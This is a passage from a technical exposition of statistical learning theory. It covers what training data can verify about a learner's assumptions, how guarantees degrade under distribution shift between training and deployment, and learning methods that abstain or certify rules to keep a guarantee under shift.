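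Müller and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can help if the class is rich enough. Suppose the class can fit every sample of N cases from P, and draw a pool of N cases. Some rule fits the whole pool. If we now draw n cases from the pool with replacement, they are an i.i.d. sample from a distribution for which a perfect rule exists, so a valid method may claim "no perfect rule" with probability at most α. If we draw them without replacement, they are an ordinary sample from P. The two ways of drawing give different results only if some case comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n²/(2N). On data from P, the method can therefore make its claim with probability at most

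α + n²/(2N)

even if every rule in the class is wrong under P. With 1,000 examples, a class that can fit 100 million and α = 5%, the limit is 5.5%, hardly better than making the claim at random one time in twenty.

Between n and n², the answer depends on the class. In regression with piecewise constant functions, a valid method can sometimes show that no function in the class is perfect even though one of them fits all the data. With linear functions, no valid method can do this once the class can fit many more than n cases.

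A developer whose network has a held-out error of 8% needs to know whether the network is close to the best in its class. If it is, the remedy is a different class or better features. If it is far from the best, more data or better training might help. When the class is very rich, the data cannot rule out that it contains a perfect rule that training has not found.

Some proofs assume nothing about the class but require the algorithm to be stable on the given distribution, meaning that removing one training example rarely changes a prediction by more than a set amount. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) gives limits on how well this can be checked by running the algorithm as a black box. Suppose "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, and the test may wrongly certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most 5%. Even if the predictions never change, ten full training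 runs give at most an 8.4% chance of certifying the algorithm as stable, and guaranteeing certification would take at least 59 runs. If the features can take infinitely many values, the number of separate full-size samples in the available data limits the chance of certification in a similar way. A mathematical proof of stability avoids these limits, and such proofs exist for simple methods such as ridge regression.

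The table sorts the assumptions by how far training data can support them.

| Assumption | Status | What data can show | What somebody has to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Tested in part | Repeated subjects and near-copies | That no other dependence links the examples |
| One fixed distribution | Tested in part | Differences between early and late records that a chosen class of rules can detect | That nothing else changed |
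| A learnable process, if not i.i.d. | Only argued for | Nothing conclusive | The whole assumption |
| Labels for every kind of case | Only argued for, unless some cases get labels at random | With random approvals, errors on cases the model rejects | That selection does not hide a group |
| Correct labels | Tested in part | Errors, if a small class fails to fit or experts relabel a sample | That the experts are right |
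| Massart noise well below 1/2, with Gaussian inputs and a halfspace | Tested, as far as the guarantee needs | That hardly any other halfspace does better | That the examples are i.i.d. |
| Massart noise up to 1/2 | No efficient test, under standard assumptions | Little in feasible time | The whole assumption |
| Gaussian or uniform inputs | Tested in part | Moments or small groups of features, which is enough for halfspaces | The exact shape, if the proof needs it |
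| A rule with low risk in the class | Tested | A held-out error rate | That the test cases are i.i.d. draws from P |
| A perfect rule in the class | Can be refuted for a small class, never confirmed | That no rule fits the sample | The whole assumption, for a rich class |
| A stable algorithm | Tested only with many full training runs | How often predictions change | A proof from the algorithm's design |

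## What remains of the guarantee when deployment data differ

Even if the training data meet every assumption of a proof, the guarantee covers only new cases from the training distribution P. Users apply the learned rule to cases from the deployment distribution Q, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how P and Q differ.

### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose a fruit seller learned to judge papayas from ripe ones and now receives mostly green ones. The mix of colours and softnesses has changed, but a papaya of a given colour and softness is as likely to be tasty as before.

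Under label shift, the share of each label changes, but cases with the same label look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients are sick, its error rate is 7.5%, and 95% of the patients it flags are sick. In general screening, where 1% of people are sick, its error rate falls to about 5%, but only 15% of the people it flags are sick. Always answering "healthy" would give an error rate of 1% there. The error rate within each label stays the same, so the overall error rate cannot exceed the larger of these two rates, which is 10% here. If the training error is zero and both labels occur in training, the error stays zero.

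In the third kind of shift, the relation between features and label changes. Suppose all cases in the running example are equally likely, the true rule is "feature 3 is yes, feature 8 is yes and feature 15 is no", and the learner has found it exactly. A new regulation then reverses the last condition. The inputs have the same distribution as before, but the learned rule now wrongly accepts an eighth of all cases and wrongly rejects another eighth, so its error rate is 25%. If the regulation had reversed every decision, the error rate would be 100%. So when the relation can change, zero error under P does not limit the error under Q. More training data would not help, and comparing unlabelled inputs would not reveal the change.

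### Exactly zero carries over, but almost zero may not

Suppose the labelling rule stays the same, and let E be the set of cases that the learned rule gets wrong. E does not depend on how often each case occurs, so the risk is P(E) in training and Q(E) in deployment.

Suppose first that P(E) = 0 and that any set of cases with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then Q(E) = 0, so the error is exactly zero in deployment too.

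Now suppose that P(E) = ε > 0, however small. Let Q draw only cases from E, in the same proportions as P. This Q puts no weight where P has none, but the learned rule is wrong on every case Q draws. Mixing cases from inside and outside E can produce any deployment error between 0 and 1.

A limit on the density ratio prevents this. If no case is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, then Q can raise the probability of E by at most a factor of B:

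risk under Q = Q(E) ≤ B · P(E) = Bε

No better bound is possible from B and ε alone if Bε is at most 1, because every case in E could be exactly B times as likely under Q.

In the running example, where all cases are equally likely and the true rule has three conditions, 126 examples gave zero error with probability above 99%. The same result holds for every deployment distribution over the same 20 features, because P gives every combination of features a positive probability. The failure probability also stays below 1%, because it depends only on the draw of the training sample. The bank that had lent only to people with a "yes" in feature 7 has no such guarantee, because Q includes applicants who had probability zero under P.

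The same argument covers labels that the features do not fully determine, provided that the label probabilities for given features stay the same. It also covers excess risk over the best predictor of any kind, which is an average of nonnegative amounts. It does not cover excess risk over the best rule in a hypothesis class, because that rule can change with the distribution.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with rules that answer "yes" below a cut-off and "no" from there upwards. Suppose the training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is "no" between 0.97 and 0.99 and "yes" everywhere else. The best cut-off is 0.97, with an error rate of 1%, so a learner that finds it has zero excess risk over the class. If all deployment cases lie between 0.99 and 1, this rule is wrong on every one, while a cut-off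 of 1 makes no errors, so the learner's excess risk rises from zero to 100%.

### The running example after a shift

Suppose feature 7 is irrelevant to the true rule, but only one training case in 100,000 is acceptable and has a "no" in feature 7. The chance that no such case appears among 26,578 examples is

(1 − 1/100,000)^26,578 ≈ 0.77

The elimination learner has a 77% chance of keeping the surplus condition "feature 7 is yes". If this is its only surplus condition, its error rate under P is 10^-5, far below the guaranteed maximum of 0.1%. A held-out test of another 26,578 cases from P would also have a 77% chance of showing no errors.

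Now suppose these cases make up 30% of deployment. The learner wrongly rejects all of them, so its error rate is 30%. The density ratio for this group is 0.3/0.00001, or 30,000. For a deployment error of at most 1%, the theorem would have to guarantee a training error of at most 0.01/30,000, about one in three million. The finite-class bound then requires about 80 million training examples.

This number covers the worst case over all conjunctions and all shifts with a density ratio up to 30,000. Someone who knew which group was rare would need only about 460,000 training examples for a 99% chance of seeing one of its members and deleting the condition. Thirteen labelled cases from deployment would give the same chance.

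The difference is just as large for testing. About 300 labelled deployment cases without an error are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate in deployment is at most 1%. With cases from P, reaching the same limit would take about 9 million tests without an error, and someone would have to know that the ratio is at most 30,000.

If the group is missing from the 26,578 training examples, the 95% upper limit on its share under P is about 0.011%, so the ratio is probably at least 2,700, but the sample cannot be used to set an upper limit on the ratio.

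### Adding the difference instead of multiplying by it

Total variation distance leads to a bound of another form. The probabilities of E under P and Q differ by at most this distance, so

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + total variation distance

This bound remains useful when the density ratio is infinite. If 2% of deployment cases are of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest are distributed as before, the deployment error is at most 2 percentage points above the training error. Combining the two approaches shows that, for any B, the deployment risk is at most Bε plus the share of deployment cases whose density ratio is above B.

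The weakness of the additive bound is that perfect learning doesn't improve it beyond the distance itself. If the other cases in the running example keep their relative frequencies, the total variation distance is just under 30%. The learner with the surplus condition really does have an error rate of 30%, but a learner that has found the exact rule gets almost the same bound:

| | Rule with the surplus condition | Exact rule |
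|---|---|---|
| Error under P | 0.001% | 0 |
| Density-ratio bound on error under Q | 30% | 0 |
| Total-variation bound on error under Q | 30% | 30% |
| Actual error under Q | 30% | 0 |

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a version of the bound that allows the labelling rule to change. It uses twice the total variation distance and adds the average disagreement between the old and new labelling rules. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a similar bound on how far the learned rule can fall short of the best rule in the class for deployment. Each shift term in that bound has a factor of two because the shift can make the learned rule do worse in deployment than in training and the best rule do better.

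### The bound with λ

Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors point out two problems with total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples when the distributions are arbitrary. It also counts differences that don't matter for the rules under consideration. They replace it with a distance that depends on the hypothesis class. For every rule h in the class,

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + D + λ

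D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q, which appears in the paper as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training risk and deployment risk that any single rule in the class achieves, so it is small only if one rule does well on both distributions.

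The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong on a deployment case, then either h* is wrong on it too or the two rules disagree. So the deployment risk of h is at most the deployment risk of h* plus the rate at which they disagree under Q.
2. The rate of disagreement under Q is at most D above the rate under P.
3. Under P, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so this rate is at most the sum of their training risks.

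The bound is the sum of these terms. It doesn't assume covariate shift, because λ accounts for any change in the labelling rule. In the running example, the regulation leaves the inputs unchanged, so D is zero, and the learned rule's training risk is also zero. No rule can match both the old and the new labels on the quarter of cases where they differ, so λ is 25%. The bound is therefore 25%, which equals the learned rule's error rate after the regulation.

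Labelled training or test cases are enough to estimate the training risk. Unlabelled cases from both distributions are enough to estimate D, but the theorem adds a term for the sampling error in that estimate. With 26,578 unlabelled cases from each distribution, VC dimension 20 and δ = 0.01, that term alone is about 0.51. A direct union bound over all pairs of conjunctions reduces it to about 0.06.

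Computing D is also hard, because it involves finding the rule that best separates training inputs from deployment inputs, which is intractable for most reasonable classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, write that all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time even for halfspaces.

λ cannot be measured without deployment labels, because it includes the deployment risk of h*. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough deployment labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a rule from other data in the first place. Nor can a better algorithm avoid it. Klivans and his co-authors prove that no learner can guarantee an error much below λ, up to a constant factor, even if it may refuse to return a rule.

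An experiment in the 2010 paper on learning from different domains applied the bound to classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The training reviews were about product types such as books and kitchen goods, and the deployment reviews were about clothing. The researchers assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise mean much the same for every product, and they estimated the distance with a linear classifier trained to tell the product types apart. This gives a lower limit on the distance, but the theorem needs an upper limit. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance was already well above 1/2, so the bound did not give a useful error rate. But more distant product types did lead to higher errors, and the formula was a good guide to how much weight to give training reviews and labelled clothing reviews. With 1,600 word features and a typical distance, the formula implies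 that once there are 3,130 labelled deployment reviews, reviews of other products only make the bound worse, however many there are.

Engineers often try to reduce D by training a network to compute features that have the same distribution in training and deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which such features, together with a low training error, do not lead to a low deployment error. To see how this can happen, suppose training cases are numbers from 0 to 1, deployment cases are numbers from 2 to 3, and the true answer is "yes" between 0.5 and 2.5. A feature that subtracts 2 from every deployment case makes the two distributions identical. But the training labels are "yes" above 0.5 and the deployment labels are now "yes" below 0.5, so a perfect rule for the training data is wrong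 on every deployment case. The transformation reduces D to zero but raises λ to 1.

### What no algorithm can do without deployment labels

If D and λ are both small, a low training error is enough for a low deployment error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition for learners that receive labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. If either condition is dropped, there are distributions P and Q on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule that satisfies the remaining assumptions gives it a deployment error of at least 50%, with probability at least 1/2.

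When D is small but λ may be large, the proof uses a fine grid of numbers, such as multiples of 0.001. The training cases are the odd multiples, all labelled "no", and the deployment cases are the even multiples. Any two cut-off rules disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of the training cases as of the deployment cases, so D is tiny. No case occurs in both distributions, so the deployment labels could be all "no" or all "yes" without violating covariate shift, and the learner's data are the same either way. Whatever rule the learner returns, its error rates in the two situations add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

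For small λ, the proof combines this grid with the earlier cut-off example. All deployment cases lie between 0.99 and 1, on grid points that never occur in training. If their labels are all "yes", a cut-off of 1 has 2% error in training and none in deployment, and if they are all "no", a cut-off of 0.97 has 1% error in training and none in deployment. So λ is at most 2% either way, but the data don't show which cut-off to use.

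The grid example reflects a common situation. With 100 yes/no features there are about 10^30 possible cases, so a training sample and a deployment sample may well have no case in common. The covariate shift assumption by itself then allows any pattern of deployment labels. The paper adds that giving each deployment point a very small weight in training would not materially change the examples. Q would then put no weight where P has none, but the density ratio would be enormous.

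Even much stronger assumptions do not always help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the two distributions are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect rule for deployment, but the total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. This doesn't contradict the bound of Bε, which starts from a rule already known to have a low error under P. Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabelled data can help, since in some settings most of the sample can consist of unlabelled deployment cases.

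### Re-weighting the training data

If the inputs have shifted and the density ratio w(x) is known, it seems natural to count each training example w(x) times. This method is called importance weighting. The weighted error of a rule h on m training examples is

(1/m) · (the sum of w(x) over the examples that h gets wrong)

Each case is w(x) times as likely under Q as under P, so the expected value of this sum, divided by m, equals the risk under Q. In the cut-off example, the weights are 100 for cases above 0.99 and zero for all others. When the deployment labels follow the same rule as in training, the weighted learner correctly moves the cut-off up to 1.

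In the realizable setting, weighting doesn't improve the finite-class guarantee, because any rule that fits every example also has a weighted error of zero. The elimination learner returns the same conjunction with or without the weights. Weighting can change which rule is best only if no rule in the class fits every example.

Large ratios make the estimate unreliable even when its expected value is correct. Suppose the rule, fixed in advance, is the conjunction with the surplus condition "feature 7 is yes", and we estimate its deployment error from 26,578 fresh cases from P. With probability 0.77, the sample contains no case that the rule gets wrong, and the estimate is zero. If the sample contains exactly one such case, that case counts 30,000 times and the estimate is 30,000/26,578, or 113%. The average over many samples is the true 30%, but no single sample can give a figure between 0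 and 113%.

Capping the weights makes the estimate stable but too low. With a cap of 100, the rare group's expected contribution falls from 30% to 0.1%.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how the required sample size depends on the weights. Let B be the largest weight and W the average of w² under P. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deployment risk is at most the weighted error plus

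(2B · ln(|H|/δ)) / (3m) + √(2W · ln(|H|/δ) / m)

In the running example, B is 30,000 and W is about 9,000. With 26,578 examples, the two terms come to about 24, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing them to 0.01 would take about 4.9 billion examples, far more than the 80 million from the density-ratio argument, which relies on some conjunction being perfect. A common rule of thumb divides m by W to get an effective sample size, which here is about three.

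The weights can also be unbounded. Suppose training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and deployment inputs follow one with standard deviation 10, both centred on zero. Cortes and her co-authors calculate that the weight of the most extreme example in a sample of size m grows like m^0.99, almost as fast as the expected total of all the weights. A few extreme examples then determine which rule the learner picks.

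Learning can provably still succeed if W is finite, though the error term in the bound then shrinks like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2), where m is the number of training examples. For two Gaussians, W is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the deployment spread. An experiment with mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions agreed with this. The weighted learner improved quickly when the training spread was 0.75 times the deployment spread, but at 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

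These calculations treat the weights as known. In practice, practitioners have to estimate them, and the estimates are least reliable where training examples are scarce, which is also where the ratio tends to be largest. Kernel mean matching chooses weights between 0 and a cap B so that the weighted training inputs have nearly the same average features as the deployment inputs, without estimating the ratio directly.

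Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, prove a bound for this method that allows for dependence between examples, such as repeated measurements along a river. One of its three terms is

B · √(ln(6/δ) / (2n))

where n is the effective number of independent examples. For B = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.49. Reducing it to 0.05 would take an effective sample of about 96,000. On three sets of real monitoring data, confidence intervals adjusted for dependence contained the true value more often than the usual ones, which had been too narrow.

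### When nearest-neighbour learning still converges

All of these bounds can be far too pessimistic. If training and deployment cases never coincide, the density ratio is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, but a learner may still succeed if they are alike in the respects that matter. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) work out when this is possible for a version of nearest-neighbour learning that chooses the label by a vote among several of the most similar training cases.

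Their learner first chooses a feature map from a given collection and then measures similarity in the new features. For example, a map might keep 4 of the original 20 features and ignore the others. They assume that the collection contains at least one map with three properties:

- It keeps all the information needed to predict the training labels as well as possible, and it leaves a gap between cases with different best answers.
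- It places every deployment case close to some training case, relative to the size of that gap.
- Whenever it places a training case and a deployment case within half the gap of each other, the best answer is the same for both.

A learner that knows such a map needs no deployment data. Its deployment risk tends to the lowest attainable risk as the training sample grows, provided that the number of voting neighbours grows at a suitable rate. Finding the map is harder, and the data required depend on which wrong maps are in the collection.

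Suppose a skin-cancer model can compare photographs by mole size or by brightness, and size is the right choice. If brightness doesn't predict the label in the training data, those data are enough to reject it. If it does, but all the deployment photographs are much brighter than the training ones, unlabelled deployment photographs are enough to reject it, because comparing by brightness places them far from every training case. But if both features predict the training labels, cover the same range in deployment as in training, and give opposite answers in deployment, only deployment labels can settle the choice.

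Training data alone are enough if every map with the first property also has the other two. Adding unlabelled deployment data is enough if every map with the first two properties also has the third. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors prove that these conditions are both sufficient and essentially necessary. When neither holds, the learner can use labelled deployment cases only to choose the map. The number of labelled cases needed for an excess risk of ε grows like 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of the collection's complexity and a logarithm of the training sample size. For maps that keep K out of D features, the complexity is at most K · log D, so D can be large. The theorems do not give the number of training examples needed, which depends on the unknown distributions, as in a proof of consistency.

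The bank from the previous section shows how much the assumption contributes. All its past borrowers have a "yes" in feature 7, and whether someone repays depends on features 3, 8 and 15. Suppose each candidate map keeps four features. Any map that keeps 3, 8 and 15 predicts the borrowers' labels perfectly. If the fourth feature is 7, the map separates applicants who have a "no" in that feature from every borrower, so the learner can reject the map using only unlabelled applications. The learner then ignores feature 7 and judges all applicants correctly.

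But suppose applicants with a "no" in feature 7 never repay. The borrowers' records and the unlabelled applications would be identical, so the learner would again ignore feature 7 and approve applicants who never repay. In this case, no map in the collection has all three properties, so the assumption is false, but the bank cannot find that out without lending to some of these applicants.

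## Methods that keep a guarantee under distribution shift

A learner that sees only labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases cannot guarantee a low error rate for every deployment distribution Q. A method that keeps a guarantee must therefore give something up. It can abstain on some cases or on a whole population, return several possible labels instead of one, or restrict in advance which shifts the guarantee covers.

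### Refusing single cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner refuse individual cases. It receives n labelled cases from the training distribution P and n unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a rule h and the set of cases it is willing to answer. Q can be any distribution, but some rule in a known class must label both training and deployment cases without error. The guarantee limits the sum of two terms:

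- Error term: the probability that the learner answers a case from Q and gets it wrong.
- Refusal term: the probability that the learner refuses a case from P.

The second term measures refusals under P because no limit on refusals under Q can hold for every Q. If deployment cases have nothing in common with training cases, a careful learner has to refuse nearly all of them. But the refusal rate under Q is at most the refusal rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

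The error term is a share of all deployment cases, including refused ones. If it is 1% and the learner refuses 90% of deployment cases, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h to the training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most deployment cases not yet refused.
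3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the deployment sample, stop. Otherwise refuse every case on which c and h disagree, including future ones, and go back to step 2.

In each round, Rejectron refuses more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. So when Rejectron stops, the answered cases where h disagrees with the true rule make up at most a share ε of the deployment sample. Rejectron never refuses a training example, so with enough training examples it rarely refuses a new case from P.

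In the bank example, all past borrowers had a "yes" in feature 7. With enough data, the only conjunctions that fit the bank's records are the true rule and the true rule plus the condition "feature 7 is yes". These two disagree on one applicant in 16. If ε is below 1/16, Rejectron declines to classify exactly these applicants, passes them to a human, and classifies all the others correctly. This also works if applicants with a "no" in feature 7 never repay, because the second conjunction is then the true one.

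Step 2 takes the most computation. Goldwasser and colleagues use an oracle for empirical risk minimization to do it. They give the oracle an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining deployment case, with the label opposite to h's. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the c they need. But the artificial labels may not fit any conjunction, so the elimination learner cannot find c, and searching every conjunction is practical only with few features.

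The guarantee also needs many examples. In the running example, with 26,578 cases of each kind and δ = 0.01, the theorem only limits the error term to 52% and the refusal term to 26%. Reducing these limits to 2% and 1% takes about 28.6 million cases of each kind, or about 890,000 if we use a direct union bound over conjunctions. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, because for some classes of VC dimension d, any such learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, even when given P and Q exactly. Without a shift, on the order of d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

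Label errors weaken the guarantee further. If we know only that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both terms are below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

An experiment with handwritten letters shows why the learner needs unlabelled deployment cases. An adversary found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, each with one pixel slightly changed. The copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to refuse from training data alone, refused 24% of the test images and had a reported error rate of 77%. A simplified version of the researchers' method, which the theorems don't cover, trained a classifier to tell test images from training images and refused those it classified as test images. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate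 and refused few ordinary letters.

Refusals can also fall mainly on people who are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method where uneven refusal would itself do harm, and recommend collecting more representative data instead.

### Refusing the whole deployment population

In testable learning with distribution shift, introduced by Klivans and colleagues, the learner either certifies a rule for the whole deployment population or refuses the population. It knows the training distribution P, for example that it is Gaussian, and assumes nothing about the inputs under Q. When some rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, the learner must meet two conditions:

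- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner certifies a rule, the rule's error rate under Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under P, the learner certifies a rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

One way to meet them is to compare moments:

1. Average every product of up to 2k features over the deployment inputs.
2. Refuse if any average is too far from its known value under P.
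3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, by least squares. Answer "yes" where p is positive and "no" elsewhere.

The proof assumes that every rule f in the class lies between two polynomials of degree k whose average squared gap under P is small. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average is nearly the same under Q as under P if the moments match. So if p is close to the lower polynomial in training, it is also close in deployment, and the gap between the two bounding polynomials stays small. Since f lies between them for every input, p is close to f in deployment.

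A conjunction with three conditions is a polynomial of degree 3, so matching averages up to degree 6 would be enough in the running example. With 20 features, that means matching the averages of 60,459 products. If P is uniform and nearly all deployment cases have a "yes" in feature 7, the test rejects the deployment data, even though feature 7 is irrelevant and the learned rule may be perfect. The general theorem also requires the averages to match to within about 1/d^(4k) for d features, which here is about 2 × 10^-16. Estimating an average that precisely would take about 10^31 cases, so the theorem shows how the required sample size grows but does not give a practical one.

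The disagreement-region method ignores differences between the training and deployment populations that cannot affect the answers. It uses the training data to narrow down the possible true rules until they disagree only in a region with little probability under P. Outside this region, the remaining rules all give the same answer, so it is correct. The learner refuses the population if too many deployment cases fall inside the region. In the bank example, the region contains the one applicant in 16 on whom the two conjunctions disagree. With ε = 1%, the learner refuses all the applicants, whereas Rejectron refuses only that sixteenth.

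This method works well for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, but it can fail for others. If the boundary is far from the origin, nearly all Gaussian training cases have the same label, and the learner cannot tell from them which direction the boundary lies in. The disagreement region then stays large unless the sample is exponentially large in d. Klivans and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If both labels appear often enough, the learner locates the boundary and checks the disagreement region. If one label is almost absent, it compares moments only up to a degree of order log(1/ε), to check that few deployment cases lie far from the origin in any direction. If this check passes, always giving the common label is accurate enough.

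Some of the resulting running times appear below. An isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, has a single peak and the same spread in every direction.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | A perfect rule on both distributions? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Not required | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Required | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
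| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Not required | About d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes/no features | Not required | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Not required | About d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |

With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third gives 10^200, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Klivans and colleagues' 2026 work on sandwiching polynomials has since reduced the degree for intersections of halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution from order ℓ⁶ to about ℓ³ at a fixed accuracy.

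Some classes have no fast learner of this kind. Two examples are monotone rules over yes/no features, where changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and convex sets under a Gaussian distribution. For a fixed accuracy, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d steps for both. But Klivans and colleagues prove that for large d, any learner that certifies rules under shift needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples, which is about a trillion for d = 1,000.

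### The error that remains when no rule is perfect

If no rule in the class is perfect on both training and deployment data, the certified error depends on λ, the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves. The general moment-matching theorem guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, so λ = 1% gives a bound of 32% + ε.

Allowing the learner to refuse does not remove the dependence on λ. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, and some rule f labels the training cases perfectly. The deployment labels either follow f or are the exact opposite, and the learner sees the same data in both situations. Completeness requires it to certify a rule, and soundness in the first situation requires that rule to be close to f. In the second situation, the same rule is wrong on nearly every deployment case. If the class contains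 the opposite of each of its rules, λ is 1 in the second situation, so a valid bound must grow roughly as fast as λ.

Later work on this kind of learning reduced the certified error to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this bound is still loose when the training and test distributions are the same, because λ is then twice opt and the bound becomes 3 · opt + ε. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of cases, the bound allows an error of about 30%, while ordinary agnostic learning guarantees an error of about 10%.

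Stavropoulos measures a rule h by its shift multiaccuracy error, which is the largest value over all rules f in the class of

(how often h and f disagree under Q) − (the error rate of f under P)

This quantity does not involve deployment labels. Suppose it is at most ε, and let f* be the rule that achieves λ. Then the share of deployment cases on which h disagrees with f* is at most ε plus the training error of f*. Adding the deployment error of f* bounds the deployment error of h by λ + ε, so the opt term disappears.

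Without a shift, this is still 2 · opt + ε. But earlier work showed how to turn any efficient method for finding such rules into an efficient ordinary agnostic learner, so the new version of the problem is at least as hard as agnostic learning. For halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution, Stavropoulos proves that statistical-query algorithms need about d^(1/ε) time.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to networks that predict numbers. The certified deployment loss, measured as root mean squared error, is at most opt + λ + ε, with opt and λ defined by the same loss. The learner compares the average squares and products of features in the training and deployment inputs. It computes these features from both samples with a kernel, a function that measures similarity between cases without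 listing every polynomial term.

The distribution of deployment inputs can be anything, but some moment of the deployment labels above the second, such as the average fourth power, must be limited. To see why, suppose a share p of deployment cases have a true value of 1/√p and the model predicts zero for them. They add p · (1/p) = 1 to the mean squared error however small p is, but if p is small enough, the deployment sample contains none of them. They also add 1/p to the average fourth power, so a limit on that average prevents p from being too small. Checking whether the limit holds requires deployment labels.

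The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which have smooth S-shaped outputs, if the training inputs are bounded, the network's parameters are bounded by constants, and averages of high powers of polynomials do not grow too fast. For a single ReLU unit, the running time contains a factor of about 2^(1/ε), or 10^30 for ε = 0.01. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the exponent also grows with the number of units in the first hidden layer and exponentially with depth. These algorithms are far from practical for the largest networks in use.

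### Converting one kind of refusal into the other

A learner that can refuse single cases can also accept or refuse a whole population, by refusing the population whenever the learner would refuse too many of its members. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that accepts or refuses whole populations can also be converted into one that refuses single cases, if the original learner works for every training distribution.

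Suppose such a learner often refuses a population Q after seeing m deployment cases. By completeness, it would rarely refuse m cases from P. Replacing m cases from P one at a time with cases from Q therefore raises the probability of refusal by a constant amount overall, so at least one replacement must raise it by at least order 1/m. Fixing suitable values for the other m − 1 cases gives a weak test of whether a single case came from P or Q.

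The algorithm combines many weak tests to divide the cases into regions. Where the learner certifies a rule for a region, the algorithm uses that rule. It refuses cases in regions that contain almost only deployment cases, which keeps the refusal term small because training cases are rare there. In regions that contain almost only training cases, it can give any answer because few deployment cases fall there. The conversion takes polynomial time but needs on the order of m² layers of tests, or about a million for m = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

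Certifying whole populations is therefore hard when P is arbitrary. An efficient learner for conjunctions that refuses single cases would also give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which accept a case if at least one conjunction in a list accepts it. Nobody has found an efficient DNF learner in decades of trying. The equivalence extends this obstacle to learners that refuse whole populations. Klivans and colleagues obtain similar hardness results for halfspaces. So efficient algorithms have to assume something about P or use another source of information.

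One such source is an expert who, before deployment, labels cases the learner chooses. The same paper gives an efficient halfspace learner that uses these queries, can refuse individual cases, and works for every P and Q. The learner estimates the direction of the boundary and answers only cases far enough from the boundary for the estimate to determine the label. It then transforms the remaining training cases so that a reasonable share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process.

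When P is known, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give faster algorithms for refusing single cases:

1. Fit a rule h to the training data by polynomial regression.
2. Among the cases that h labels "yes", look for a polynomial whose average is much larger in deployment than in training. Do the same for the cases that h labels "no".
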